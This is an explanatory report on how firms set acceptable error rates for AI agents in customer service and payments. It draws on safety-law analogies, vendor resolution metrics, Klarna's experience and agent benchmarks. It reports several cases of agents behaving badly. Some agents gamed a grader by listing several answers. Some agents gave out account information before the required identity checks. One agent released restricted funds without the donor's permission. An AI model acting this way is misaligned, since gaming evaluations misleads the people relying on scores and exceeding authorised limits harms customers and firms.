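Irreversible harm also makes the rule harder to apply. The firm can replace lost money, but money can't restore records that had no backup or make leaked medical details private again, so any figure for L in these cases is partly arbitrary. Payments are also hard to reverse, so Srivastava sets the catch rate of an audit after payment at zero. Any money the audit recovers reduces the loss per error instead.

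When one model handles every case, its errors can happen all at once. A shop that issues 10,000 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong loses about $4,000 a day if the errors are scattered. If the agent instead works perfectly for 99 days, then misreads a new returns policy and gets every refund wrong for a day, the average error rate is still 1%, but the shop loses $400,000 in that one day. Human clerks can misread a policy too, but they would rarely all misread it in the same way on the same morning. The rule undervalues spot checks in this case because a person who looked at five refunds that morning would almost certainly notice the problem and could stop the rest.

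Errors can also spread when an agent's later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per action rise with a, the share of actions that go unreviewed. The cost per action is then

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, and β is the strength of the spreading. If β is zero, the all-or-none rule returns. If β is large enough, reviewing some of the actions is cheapest. In the book's example, h is a third of the review cost, so the simple rule would recommend no review, yet the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. By this formula, though, that policy is only about 3% cheaper than reviewing nothing, so the case for partial review depends heavily on how strongly errors really spread.

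Finally, some losses fall on people outside the firm. When an agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the customer loses $40 and the shop keeps it. L is negative in the shop's accounts, so a shop following the rule would never check such refusals. Counting the customer's loss as the shop's would correct this.

British safety law goes further. The courts let an employer skip a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, according to HSE, the workplace safety regulator. IMechE's *how engineering firms balance safety measures and cost* quotes HSE's example that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that would kill 150 people plainly would not. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major-hazard sites, mentions a suggested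 upper limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. A firm that applied a factor of ten to the supplier payments would lower its threshold from one error in 1,800 to one in 18,000. The legal test concerns death and injury, so applying it to payments would be voluntary.

### Other ways to set the threshold

A firm could instead require the agent to match the error rate of the people it replaces. The firm then doesn't have to put a price on errors, and its customers already tolerate that rate. This is probably the easiest standard to defend to a customer who complains.

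An agent that matches the human error rate can still do more harm. Its errors may be larger or all of one kind, and the human rate may depend on safeguards that are removed along with the staff. If clerks get 1% of refunds wrong and a supervisor catches 80% of those errors, customers experience an error rate of 0.2%. An agent with the clerks' error rate and no supervisor gives them five times as many errors. On cost alone, however, requiring the agent to match the human rate can be too strict. If a clerk costs $6 per refund and gets 2% wrong, an unreviewed agent that costs almost nothing to run is cheaper than the clerk at any error rate below 17%, although above 6.25% reviewing the agent's work would be cheaper still.

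A firm can forbid errors that no saving could justify. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical errors, such as a wrong amount or a payment recorded as a receipt, and a good overall score cannot make up for exceeding one. Without such limits, a system that always gets the sign of an amount wrong could still score 90% if the sign counts for 10% of the score. Srivastava similarly uses vetoes that override every other rating.

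A ban works best when the firm can enforce it through the agent's tools. An agent with no tool for deleting a database cannot delete it that way, whatever mistakes it makes. But a firm cannot remove an agent's ability to pay the wrong supplier without also removing its ability to pay the right one. The firm can limit payments to approved accounts, but then staff must handle every new supplier, and some wrong payments will still get through. No finite test can confirm that an agent will never make errors like these.

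Aviation and industrial safety set absolute targets, which become stricter as the harm gets worse. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for aircraft makers, gives these limits for failures of aircraft systems:

| Worst effect of the failure | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
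| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. This gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all severe accidents caused by system failures. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. The FAA adds that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

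Factory machinery has comparable limits. *IEC 62061*, a summary of the international standard by the safety-equipment maker Pilz, lists three limits on the rate of dangerous hardware failures, from fewer than one per 100,000 hours to fewer than one per 10 million. In hazardous industries, the usual limits on a person's total risk of death are one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for the public, according to the consultancy Risktec.

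Absolute targets protect outsiders equally well whether or not the firm would gain from taking the risk. The main objection to using them for agents is that nobody can show that an agent meets them. According to the software company itemis, the numerical limits in industrial safety standards cover random hardware failures, while probabilities mean little for faults in a specification or in software. The standards therefore also regulate how engineers develop the system, as does the FAA when a system is too complex to test exhaustively.

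This objection applies only partly to agents, because they do fail at random and repeated trials can measure how often. But an agent may fail every time on a kind of request that the trials left out. The required error rate also depends on whether it is measured per hour or per action. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would need an error rate of one in 100 million actions to stay within a limit of one error per 100,000 hours.

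HSE's guidance suggests a way to combine these standards. It requires action on intolerable risks almost regardless of cost, applies the gross-disproportion test to risks in a middle band, and usually accepts established good practice for the smallest risks. A firm could likewise forbid some actions, cap the total loss from others, and use the break-even rule only within those limits. For small refunds that the firm can reverse, the break-even rule may be enough. For a change that could destroy customers' records, the firm should decide based on the limits before comparing review costs.

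### Assisting a person and acting alone

The required error rate also depends on whether a person can reject the agent's mistakes before they take effect, as a programmer can with a coding assistant's bad suggestions. Rabanser and colleagues would therefore accept an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks as an assistant, but not to act unattended. In Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary on their study's website, they call such an agent unacceptable for automated customer service and database management.

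The break-even rule justifies review when errors are costly, but not for every action. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time is cheaper without review whenever an error costs less than $25. A shop could therefore let it hand out $5 vouchers unreviewed. For $20,000 payments, the same agent would be a poor choice even with a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors, because the remaining errors would still lose the firm an average of $200 per payment.

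An assistant's usefulness also depends on whether its user notices its mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* re-examines an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60.0% for those who also received an overview of how to prompt it. The consultants with GPT-4 worked faster, but the time saved was worth the extra errors only if catching and undoing each wrong answer later took the equivalent of less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Newer models would probably do better on that problem, but consultants may still struggle to spot bad advice on harder ones.

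Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A firm could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a test environment. How much the requirements should rise depends on d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a firm tolerates a share T of wrong actions, an agent under review can have an error rate of up to T/(1 − d), while an agent without review must stay within T. For a shop that tolerates 1% wrong refunds and has reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the limit is 5% with review and 1% without.

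Srivastava applies the same idea to four levels of authority: recommending an action, carrying it out after approval, acting alone up to a limit, and acting alone without one. Evidence from a lower level never counts towards a higher one. In the invented refund example, the agent that only recommends refunds can expand, while the fully autonomous version may run only in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect. The rule is strict, since an agent's raw error rate may well stay the same when its authority grows. But if few wrong refunds go out under approval, that is partly because staff stopped some of them, so a firm that wants to remove the approval step needs to know how often the agent was wrong before staff stepped in.

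## Customer service: tolerated errors and measured performance

Many firms already let agents answer customers without review. The performance figure these firms most often publish is the share of conversations that the agent finishes without human help. This indicates how much work the agent saves the staff but not how often the agent is wrong, so a firm can't compare it with its error tolerance.

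### Four ways to count a finished case

Discussions of service agents often mix up four quantities:

- *Cases closed without a person*, which vendors usually call the resolution rate or the automation rate.
- *Cases closed correctly*, in which the customer got the right answer and the agent made the right changes to the records.
- *Policy violations*, in which the agent broke a rule, for example by skipping an identity check, even if it owed the customer the refund.
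- *Repeat contacts*, in which the customer comes back about the same problem.

The invented figures below compare two agents that each receive 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 800 | 600 |
| Closed correctly | 680 | 588 |
| Closed wrongly | 120 | 12 |
| Broke a policy | 60 | 6 |
| Customer came back | 80 | 20 |

Agent C has a higher closure rate, 80% against 60%, but makes ten times as many mistakes. Repeat contacts reveal only some of these mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 120 customers who got a wrong answer come back, along with 30 who got a right answer but found it unclear. The other 70 who got a wrong answer never return, perhaps because they believed the agent when it told them no refund was due. Some policy violations also occur in cases that end correctly, so neither the outcome nor a complaint would reveal them.

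Agent D hands 200 more cases to staff and avoids 108 wrong answers. If a clerk costs $6 per case and gets these cases right, the extra handovers cost $1,200. Agent D is therefore cheaper if a wrong answer costs the firm more than about $11.

### What the published rates count

Vendors' resolution rates vary widely, partly because vendors differ in how they count customers who stop replying. *The AI resolution rate gap* (Jovanović, 2026) compared the claims on twelve vendors' websites in September 2026. Ten published a rate, from 60% to "up to 98%", while Sierra published none. Only Intercom, Zendesk and Help Scout defined a resolution, and all three can count a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying. Zendesk waits 72 hours and has a language model judge whether the last reply was relevant. Intercom stops counting the conversation as resolved if the customer returns.

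Jovanović wrote the comparison for Outlearn, which sells a competing agent, and also recounted 29,003 conversations that Outlearn's own agent handled between October 2025 and August 2026. The agent closed 45.9% of them and handed 5.7% to a person. In the remaining 48.4%, the customer left or stopped replying. The resolution rate for these conversations depends on how the silent customers count:

| Treatment of silent customers | Resolution rate |
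|---|---|
| Count as unresolved | 45.9% |
| Left out of the total | 88.9% |
| Count as resolved | 94.3% |

Outlearn would match the 76% average that Intercom advertises if its agent had helped about 62% of the customers who stopped replying. The data don't show whether it did. Even the lowest rate counts closed conversations, some of which may have ended with a wrong answer.

Changes in a vendor's rate over time can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic, which supplied the model for Intercom's agent, Fin, reported in its case study *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* that Fin resolved 51% of conversations on average. Intercom (2026) later reported 67%, with more than 7,000 teams using Fin, and by September it was advertising 76% across more than 12,000 customers.

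Intercom changed its resolution rate calculation between the last two figures. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* illustrates the change with a firm that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, could answer only 500 under the firm's escalation rules, and resolved 250. The old resolution rate was 250/750, or 33%, and the new one is 250/500, or 50%. The automation rate, which divides the 250 by all 1,000 conversations, is 25% either way.

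The new rate is a fair measure of how Fin does when it gets the chance to answer. But dropping 12% of conversations from the total would be enough to raise the rate from 67% to 76%, even if Fin helped no more customers. A firm tracking its own progress is safer using the automation rate. As Jovanović points out, Intercom and Help Scout also charge per resolution, so a generous definition of "resolution" can bring in more money.

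*Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's community forum, describes one customer's manual check of Fin's resolution count. The customer reports that Fin took part in 40 tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, 9 of which the customer considered unsolved. By that count, the resolution rate was 17.5% (7 of 40), not the 40% shown on the dashboard. The sample is tiny and comes from someone with a grievance, but any firm could repeat the check on a few hundred of its own closed tickets.

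### Klarna and the return of human staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has published more than most firms about its service agent. FF News carried the agent's early 2024 launch announcement as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. In its first month the agent held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's service chats. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the agent as with human staff and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

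The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence of quality than the number of chats. However, Klarna did not give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 20% to 15% or from 4% to 3%. An assistant that gives convincing wrong answers could also reduce repeat inquiries, at least for a while.

The savings are clearer. Klarna's customer service costs fell from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in the two years to early 2025, according to company results (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). In November 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time employees, up from 700, and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). All of these figures come from Klarna, and none of them measures how often the assistant makes errors.

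Klarna nevertheless began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025. That May, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a second-hand account, describes a plan for AI to answer the easy questions and for people, some of them recruited from Klarna's own customers, to provide a premium service. The assistant's workload kept growing. Klarna therefore seems to have changed which requests go to people while still automating most of the work.

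Other firms have also reversed course. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna and Ford among companies that are rehiring because AI did not deliver the results they expected, though Ford's case concerned quality control. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites some studies in which about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That share covers all kinds of work and combines rehiring with regret, so it doesn't measure how often an AI service agent's errors were the cause.

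### Repeated trials with emotional customers

Unlike these production reports, a benchmark can check every outcome. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 tasks in ten settings, including a shop, an airline, a phone company and a bank. A language model plays each customer with a set mood, such as anxiety, frustration or excitement, and set levels of politeness, urgency and trust. If the agent keeps asking needless questions, the customer can end the conversation, and the attempt then fails. Each agent tries every task three times.

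| Agent | Model playing the customer | Single attempt | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3 | 55.9% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Qwen3 | 51.9% | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | 78.6% | 66.5% |

With Qwen3 simulating the customer, the strongest agents completed about a third of the tasks in all three trials. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, every agent scored higher, and GLM-5.3 completed two thirds. The choice of simulated customer therefore affected scores far more than the choice between the two best agents. It also affected how consistently an agent could repeat a success. After solving a randomly chosen task once, GLM-5.3 had a 61% chance of solving it on both of the next two attempts with Qwen3 as the customer and an 85% chance with GLM-5.2.

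All the models had downloadable weights, so the leading closed models may do better. Still, a firm that tests its agent on one kind of simulated customer could badly misjudge how it will do with real customers.

The agents mostly failed at ordinary parts of the job. A language model classified the faults in 6,961 failed attempts, many of which were made by small models. Misunderstanding the request accounted for 15.9% of the faults and doing things in the wrong order for 13.7%, while ignoring the customer's feelings accounted for less than 1.7% in every setting. So more sympathetic wording would probably fix little, and Singh and colleagues found that sympathetic replies tended to come with more follow-up questions, which lengthen the conversation.

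### Comparing agents with human staff

The fairest comparison would be with the staff who did the work before, graded by the same rules on the same kinds of request. In its announcement, Klarna compares its assistant with staff on satisfaction and repeat inquiries but gives no error rate for either. The vendors' resolution rates come with no equivalent figure for human staff. None of these figures show whether agents make more mistakes than the people they replace.

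Singh and colleagues had a person attempt some of the tasks that every model had failed, using the same tools and policies. The person completed them, which shows that the tasks were possible, but the result doesn't give a general human success rate because the researchers chose tasks that were hard for models. In one published transcript, a customer asks whether a camera is rugged enough for outdoor use. The human operator says yes, although the product record lists only the camera's resolution, colour, price and availability and whether it is waterproof. A quality check that looked only at the final order would miss this mistake, whether a person or a model made it.

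A firm that compares its agent with its staff also has to allow for differences in how hard their requests are. Suppose staff get 99% of easy requests and 90% of hard ones right, and the agent gets 97% and 80%. If nine in ten of the agent's requests are easy, it is right 95.3% of the time. If only one in five of the staff's requests is easy, they are right 91.8% of the time. The agent then has the better average even though it is worse at both kinds of request. To make the comparison fair, the firm can send a random sample of requests to each and have graders judge the answers without knowing who wrote them.

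### Tolerances for four kinds of request

The tolerances below are illustrative because costs differ between firms. The last column shows how often GLM-5.3 succeeded in all three trials of τ-Emotion-Bench, first with the Qwen3 customer and then with the GLM-5.2 customer.

| Request | Possible harm | Tolerated rate of wrong actions | Closest repeated-trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | A second call, a missed delivery | 5% | None |
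| Refund | Money lost, or a refund wrongly refused | 1% | Shop tasks: 45.7% / 94.3% |
| Identity change | A thief takes over the account | 0.01% | Phone company tasks: 2.9% / 40.0% |
| Complaint | A lost customer, needless compensation | 5%, with a cap on payments | None |

*Order status* is the easiest request to hand over to an agent. The agent only has to read the records, so the firm doesn't have to give it any tool that changes them. A wrong answer may make a customer stay at home for a parcel that doesn't come, but it usually just leads to another call.

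For refunds, how close GLM-5.3 comes to a 1% error tolerance depends on which model simulated the customer. It failed 30% of single attempts at the shop tasks when Qwen3 played the customer and 3.3% when GLM-5.2 did. In Microsoft's ThinkingBox test, 43% of failed attempts left an unwanted change in the database. If the same share applied here, GLM-5.3 would take a wrong action in about 13% of cases with the Qwen3 customer, far above the tolerance, and about 1.4% with the GLM-5.2 customer, which is close to it. The 43% comes from other models and other tasks, so a shop would need to measure its own share before relying on either estimate.

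*Identity changes*, such as a new email address or phone number, need a much stricter limit because whoever controls the account can then ask for refunds. Even at a limit of one wrong change in 10,000, a firm that makes 1,000 changes a day would get one wrong every ten days. GLM-5.3 failed about 40% of single attempts at the phone company tasks with the easier customer. If only one in a hundred of those failures changed the wrong account, that would be 0.4% of all attempts, or 40 times the limit.

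An agent checking a caller's identity can also turn away the real customer or let in an impostor. Sierra found the first problem in its tests of voice agents, where identity checks were the main bottleneck. Once an agent misheard a letter in a name or email address, every later step failed. With realistic noise and interruptions, the voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before replying.

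Letting in an impostor is more dangerous than turning away a real customer, because it can lead to an emptied account rather than wasted time. There are signs of this mistake in τ-Emotion-Bench's phone company tasks, where 11.9% of the faults involved giving out information before the required checks. A firm can reduce this risk by having ordinary software check the customer's details and unlock the account tools only if they match those on file.

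Complaints are harder to grade because the right outcome is partly a matter of judgement. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, simulated 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. The customer revealed the facts gradually, as the agent asked questions. Agents often offered compensation before they understood the problem, and did much better when they had all the facts from the start.

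The same test shows that an agent can close a complaint without handling it well. Simulated hotel guests accepted proposals from Llama 3.3, an older model, 76% of the time, but a language model judging how it handled the complaints gave it an average of 2.4 out of 5. Higher compensation did not guarantee better service either, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly outscored GPT-5 while offering 15% less. Written guidance on procedure raised GPT-5's score from 3.45 to 3.92. A firm could therefore start by giving its agent a procedure and a payment limit, and leave larger claims to staff. Newer models may need less guidance, but an agent rewarded for closing cases will still have a reason to pay too early.

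### Liability for a wrong answer

An agent can cost a firm money even if it has no tools for changing anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

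According to the tribunal, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. He had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

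The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum is small. But a chatbot that misstates a policy may misstate it to everyone who asks, and a hundred similar awards would total about C$65,000 in damages alone. The case also shows that the firm can bear the loss from a wrongly refused refund instead of the customer, at least when the firm's agent promised the money.

A rule that counts a chat as resolved when the customer stops replying would probably have counted Moffatt's, since he got a clear answer and left to buy his tickets. Nobody noticed the error until he asked for the money. To find such errors sooner, a firm has to check a sample of its agent's answers, including ones nobody has complained about, against its policies.

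Some laws also require firms to keep people available. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance gives consumers the right to ask for a person when a firm uses chatbots or similar online tools. They can do so before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the directive from June 2026. A lender that uses an AI agent to sell loans online in the EU therefore needs staff who can take over a conversation, even if the agent rarely makes errors.

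## Finance: tolerated errors and measured performance

A finance department can tolerate fairly frequent errors in an early step if a later step catches them before money leaves the company. The error rate it accepts from an agent therefore depends on which step the agent performs.

### One invoice from receipt to payment

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures to their causes, describes an agent processing a $45,000 invoice from a supplier, Acme Consulting. Company policy requires the procurement department to review any invoice over $25,000, but the agent's outdated written procedure sets the limit at $50,000. The agent looks up Acme and finds that it is an approved supplier with a low risk rating. The same record has a flag requiring procurement review, but the procedure doesn't tell the agent to check for it. The agent then finds a purchase order for the same amount and concludes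 that the invoice matches, although procurement hasn't yet approved the order.

The agent followed its instructions throughout, so it would probably make the same mistake on every trial. How much the mistake costs depends on when somebody notices it:

| Step | Possible error | How the firm can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the invoice | Wrong amount or supplier | Correct the draft |
| Match it to the order and the goods received | Missing goods overlooked | Hold the invoice and query it |
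| Approve it | Required review skipped | Withdraw the approval |
| Post it to the ledger | Wrong account | Post a reversing entry |
| Release the payment | Wrong bank account, or a second payment | Cancel it in time, or ask for the money back |

In the last row, reversal is no longer under the firm's control. The *CPMI Glossary*, a list of payment terms from the Bank for International Settlements, calls a transfer provisional while one of the parties still has the right to revoke it. Once that right ends, a firm that has paid the wrong supplier depends on the supplier to return the money.

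Even the reversible steps can mislead an agent. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents in changing environments, includes a task with six supplier invoices. The agent must compare each line with the purchase order and the record of goods received, a check called *three-way matching*, and post only the invoices that match fully. In one version, the warehouse corrects a receipt for rejected units during the task, so an invoice that matched no longer does. In another, the accounting system returns only "submitted" after the first posting, and the agent must check the ledger to find out what happened. An agent that assumed the posting had failed might post the invoice twice.

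### Straight-through processing

*Straight-through processing* means completing a transaction from start to finish without manual handling. BIS's definition covers trades and payments and rules out retyping or reformatting data. The Federal Reserve's *Saving Time, Reducing Costs and Mitigating Risks with Straight-Through Processing* applies the term to business payments, including the invoice and the remittance information, which shows the supplier what a payment is for.

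IBM's *What is straight-through processing?* defines the straight-through rate as the percentage of the process that is automated. For invoices, a firm might instead count the share processed without human involvement. Both rates measure saved labour, much as the resolution rate does in customer service, and a firm can raise either by weakening its checks.

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month and automatically pays only those that match the order to the cent. If 7,000 invoices match, the straight-through rate is 70%. If the firm then accepts differences of up to 2% and 8,500 invoices pass, the rate rises to 85%, but the firm also pays overcharges of up to 2%. That can still be sensible, because the firm risks at most $10 on a $500 invoice, which may be less than the cost of having someone check it.

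ICAEW's *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, an article from a British accountancy body, argues that 99.9% accuracy is too low for most accounting. At that rate, ten of 10,000 records would be wrong, and those ten could be critical. The article says some work needs certainty, such as balancing journals and making totals equal the sum of their parts. But ordinary software can check these exactly, whoever prepared the figures. An agent's error rate matters more for mistakes that leave the totals correct, such as charging a cost to the wrong account or paying the wrong supplier.

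### How later checks make room for errors

An invented example shows how much room the later checks can create. An agent records 10,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 100 errors. Three-way matching stops 80 of them. A second person has to approve each payment and stops half of the remaining 20, so ten wrong payments go out, or 0.1% of the total. With one reviewer, the agent's error rate could be as high as T/(1 − d). With two checks in a row, whose catch rates are d₁ and d₂, the limit becomes

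T / ((1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)).

With T at 0.1% and catch rates of 0.8 and 0.5, the agent's limit is 1%. But d₂ must be the share of errors the second check catches among those the first check missed, which are often the hardest to see. The amount on Acme's invoice matched its order, and an approver following the same outdated procedure would have passed it too. If the approver catches none of the errors that matching misses, the agent's limit falls to 0.5%.

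An *amount limit* reduces the loss per error instead of the number of errors. It suits agents fairly well, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in Princeton's τ-bench transcripts. A limit on each payment is not enough, because an agent that can send $1,000 can send it a hundred times. A daily cap of, say, $10,000 also limits the loss on a day when every payment goes wrong.

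*Reconciliation* means checking that records from two different entities match, such as a firm's ledger and its bank statement. The records must come from different entities because a report written by the agent that kept the ledger could repeat the ledger's errors. Reconciliation usually finds a wrong payment only after the money has gone. Its main value for unreviewed agents is stopping a repeated error early, so a firm that reconciles daily may lose one day's wrong payments instead of a month's.

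Auditors plan their work around *materiality*, the size of error that could change the decisions of someone relying on a company's accounts. If an auditor sets it at $500,000, the company could send $20,000 to the wrong supplier and still receive a clean audit opinion. Materiality is therefore a tolerance for the accounts as a whole, and is far too loose for individual payments.

### Tests of analysts' work

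The best-known finance tests for agents cover research and modelling. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on Finance Agent, a test of financial analysts' core tasks, with 69.47% as of November 19, 2026, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56%. Inkling 2 Small scored 67.54% at $0.18 per test, while Fable 5.2 cost $4.83 per test, so paying more added little accuracy.

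These scores probably overstate how often models get the whole answer right. In the June version of the test, the main score gave partial credit, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026). The top score then was just under 58%, but every model answered fewer than 46% of the questions perfectly.

APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, is a benchmark of tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. When *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in January, the best agent completed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. By late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%. The agents improved greatly, but Mercor had also changed the test, cutting it to 80 tasks per profession and adding details that some tasks lacked (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*).

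In a sample banking task, the agent edits a model of a merger and reports eight percentages to two decimal places. It fails the task if any of them is wrong. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3% of the banking tasks on a single attempt in September. But Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives 55.7% as the highest banking score, so the result seems to depend heavily on how Mercor ran and graded the test.

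Bennett and colleagues also report results from repeated runs for the three professions combined. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4, at 56.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest single-attempt score, at 68.6%. Results varied partly because agents searched the company's messages for a missing detail in some runs but not in others. Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15% of its runs, though it benefited more from searching than any other model. Developers could reduce this inconsistency by making the search a required step.

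Mercor had also found in July that some agents raised their scores by giving several answers to a question with one correct answer, because the grader checked only whether the correct answer was among them. A banker could perhaps pick the right figure from a list, but a payment must have one amount, so these inflated scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would pay bills.

Success at analysts' tasks is a poor guide to success at routine payments. A merger model is a long, one-off job that needs judgement, and a colleague normally reads the result before anyone acts on it. Matching invoices is short and repetitive, but the agent must do it thousands of times without losing its place. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders. If it skips one invoice, it may apply every later decision to the wrong record. Even with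 an independent 99.99% chance of getting each line right, the agent has only a 14% chance of finishing the file without an error.

The prediction can be too low or too high. An agent that gets a third of its merger models wrong may match simple invoices almost perfectly, and an agent that researches well may still skip line 12,000 of a long file.

### Tests of bookkeeping

Bookkeeping tests come closer to payment work. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), by the accounting software company DualEntry, covers 101 mostly small tasks. In one, the agent records a printer's $2,400 bill for marketing brochures. Each model attempted every task three times. In the October results, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 91.1%, and passed 86.1% of tasks in all three runs.

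A task counts as passed in the headline figure if at least two of its three runs pass, so the figure is not quite a single-attempt success rate. Together, the two percentages imply that Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on between 89% and 92% of single attempts. Grok 4.7's headline score of 88.1% overstates its single-attempt success rate by more. It passed 14 tasks in exactly two runs, which puts that rate between 83% and 87%.

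Even Gemini 4 Argon, the best agent overall, had a failure rate of roughly 8% to 11%, about ten times the 1% that the checks in the invented example would allow. Some failures would be harmless, but some passing drafts would cause harm, because a draft needs a score of only 0.8 to pass and may contain a wrong detail. The agents saved drafts but never posted them, so the test leaves out the steps that are hardest to reverse. Results also varied by task. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all 12 bank reconciliations, while Gemini 4 Argon completed nine.

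Closing a company's books at month-end is much harder. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 160 such tasks, with eight attempts at each. An agent has to find the relevant files itself, about seven or eight per task. To pass fully, it must meet every item on a checklist that averages 14 items.

| Test | Work | Attempts | Best share passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
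| DualEntry, October 2026 | Routine accounting tasks | 3 | 86.1% |
| APEX-Agents, September 2026 | Banking, consulting and law | 4 | 56.3% |
| APEX-Accounting, July 2026 | Month-end close | 8 | 2.6% |

The best pass@8 on APEX-Accounting was 21.5%, and 58% of the tasks were never completed by any model. Most failures therefore came from a lack of ability rather than variation between runs. The test probably understates how well agents would do in an ordinary accounts office, since Mercor selected tasks that earlier models had done badly. Mercor also left out tasks in which an accountant would ask a colleague for clarification.

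Reconciliation can miss an error. In one example, a law firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an expense instead of as costs advanced for a client. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the balance of client advances in two records, found zero in both and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. The records agreed because the fees were missing from both. The agent had found the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that explained how to treat them.

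Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and found that most failed because of reasoning errors and none mainly because of tool use. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. A rule that keeps such funds locked until a person confirms the donor's permission would stop an error like this, but a limit on the amount released might not.

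This differs from an earlier finding in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) that agents had more trouble finding files, logging in and delivering their results than doing the mathematics. The two tests cover different work, but newer agents may also have become better at using their tools.

Newer models have improved on month-end work. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5% of checklist items, compared with 56.4% for the best model in July, though the test now has 100 tasks instead of 160. Mercor says the best models still complete only a small share of whole tasks on the first try and cannot yet reliably close the books.

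Bookkeeping over several months adds another difficulty, because an error in January's closing balance becomes an error in February's opening balance. AccountingBench, which the company Penrose published in 2025, used a year of a real software company's finances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* took the results as a sign that popular language models were unsuited to accurate accounting. Those models are several generations old, but the benchmark still resembles a bookkeeper's job more closely than a set of separate tasks does.

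### Agents compared with fixed rules

For many finance tasks, the realistic alternative to an agent is software with fixed rules. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, compared the two on the tax filings of simulated Brazilian companies. They planted errors in the records and scored each system by the money its mistakes would cost. A missed error costs the fine set by Brazilian law, often multiplied by the chance that the tax authority finds it. A false alarm costs R$250 of an accountant's time.

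For the kind of error that leaves tax unpaid, the expected cost is

p × 1.75 × v,

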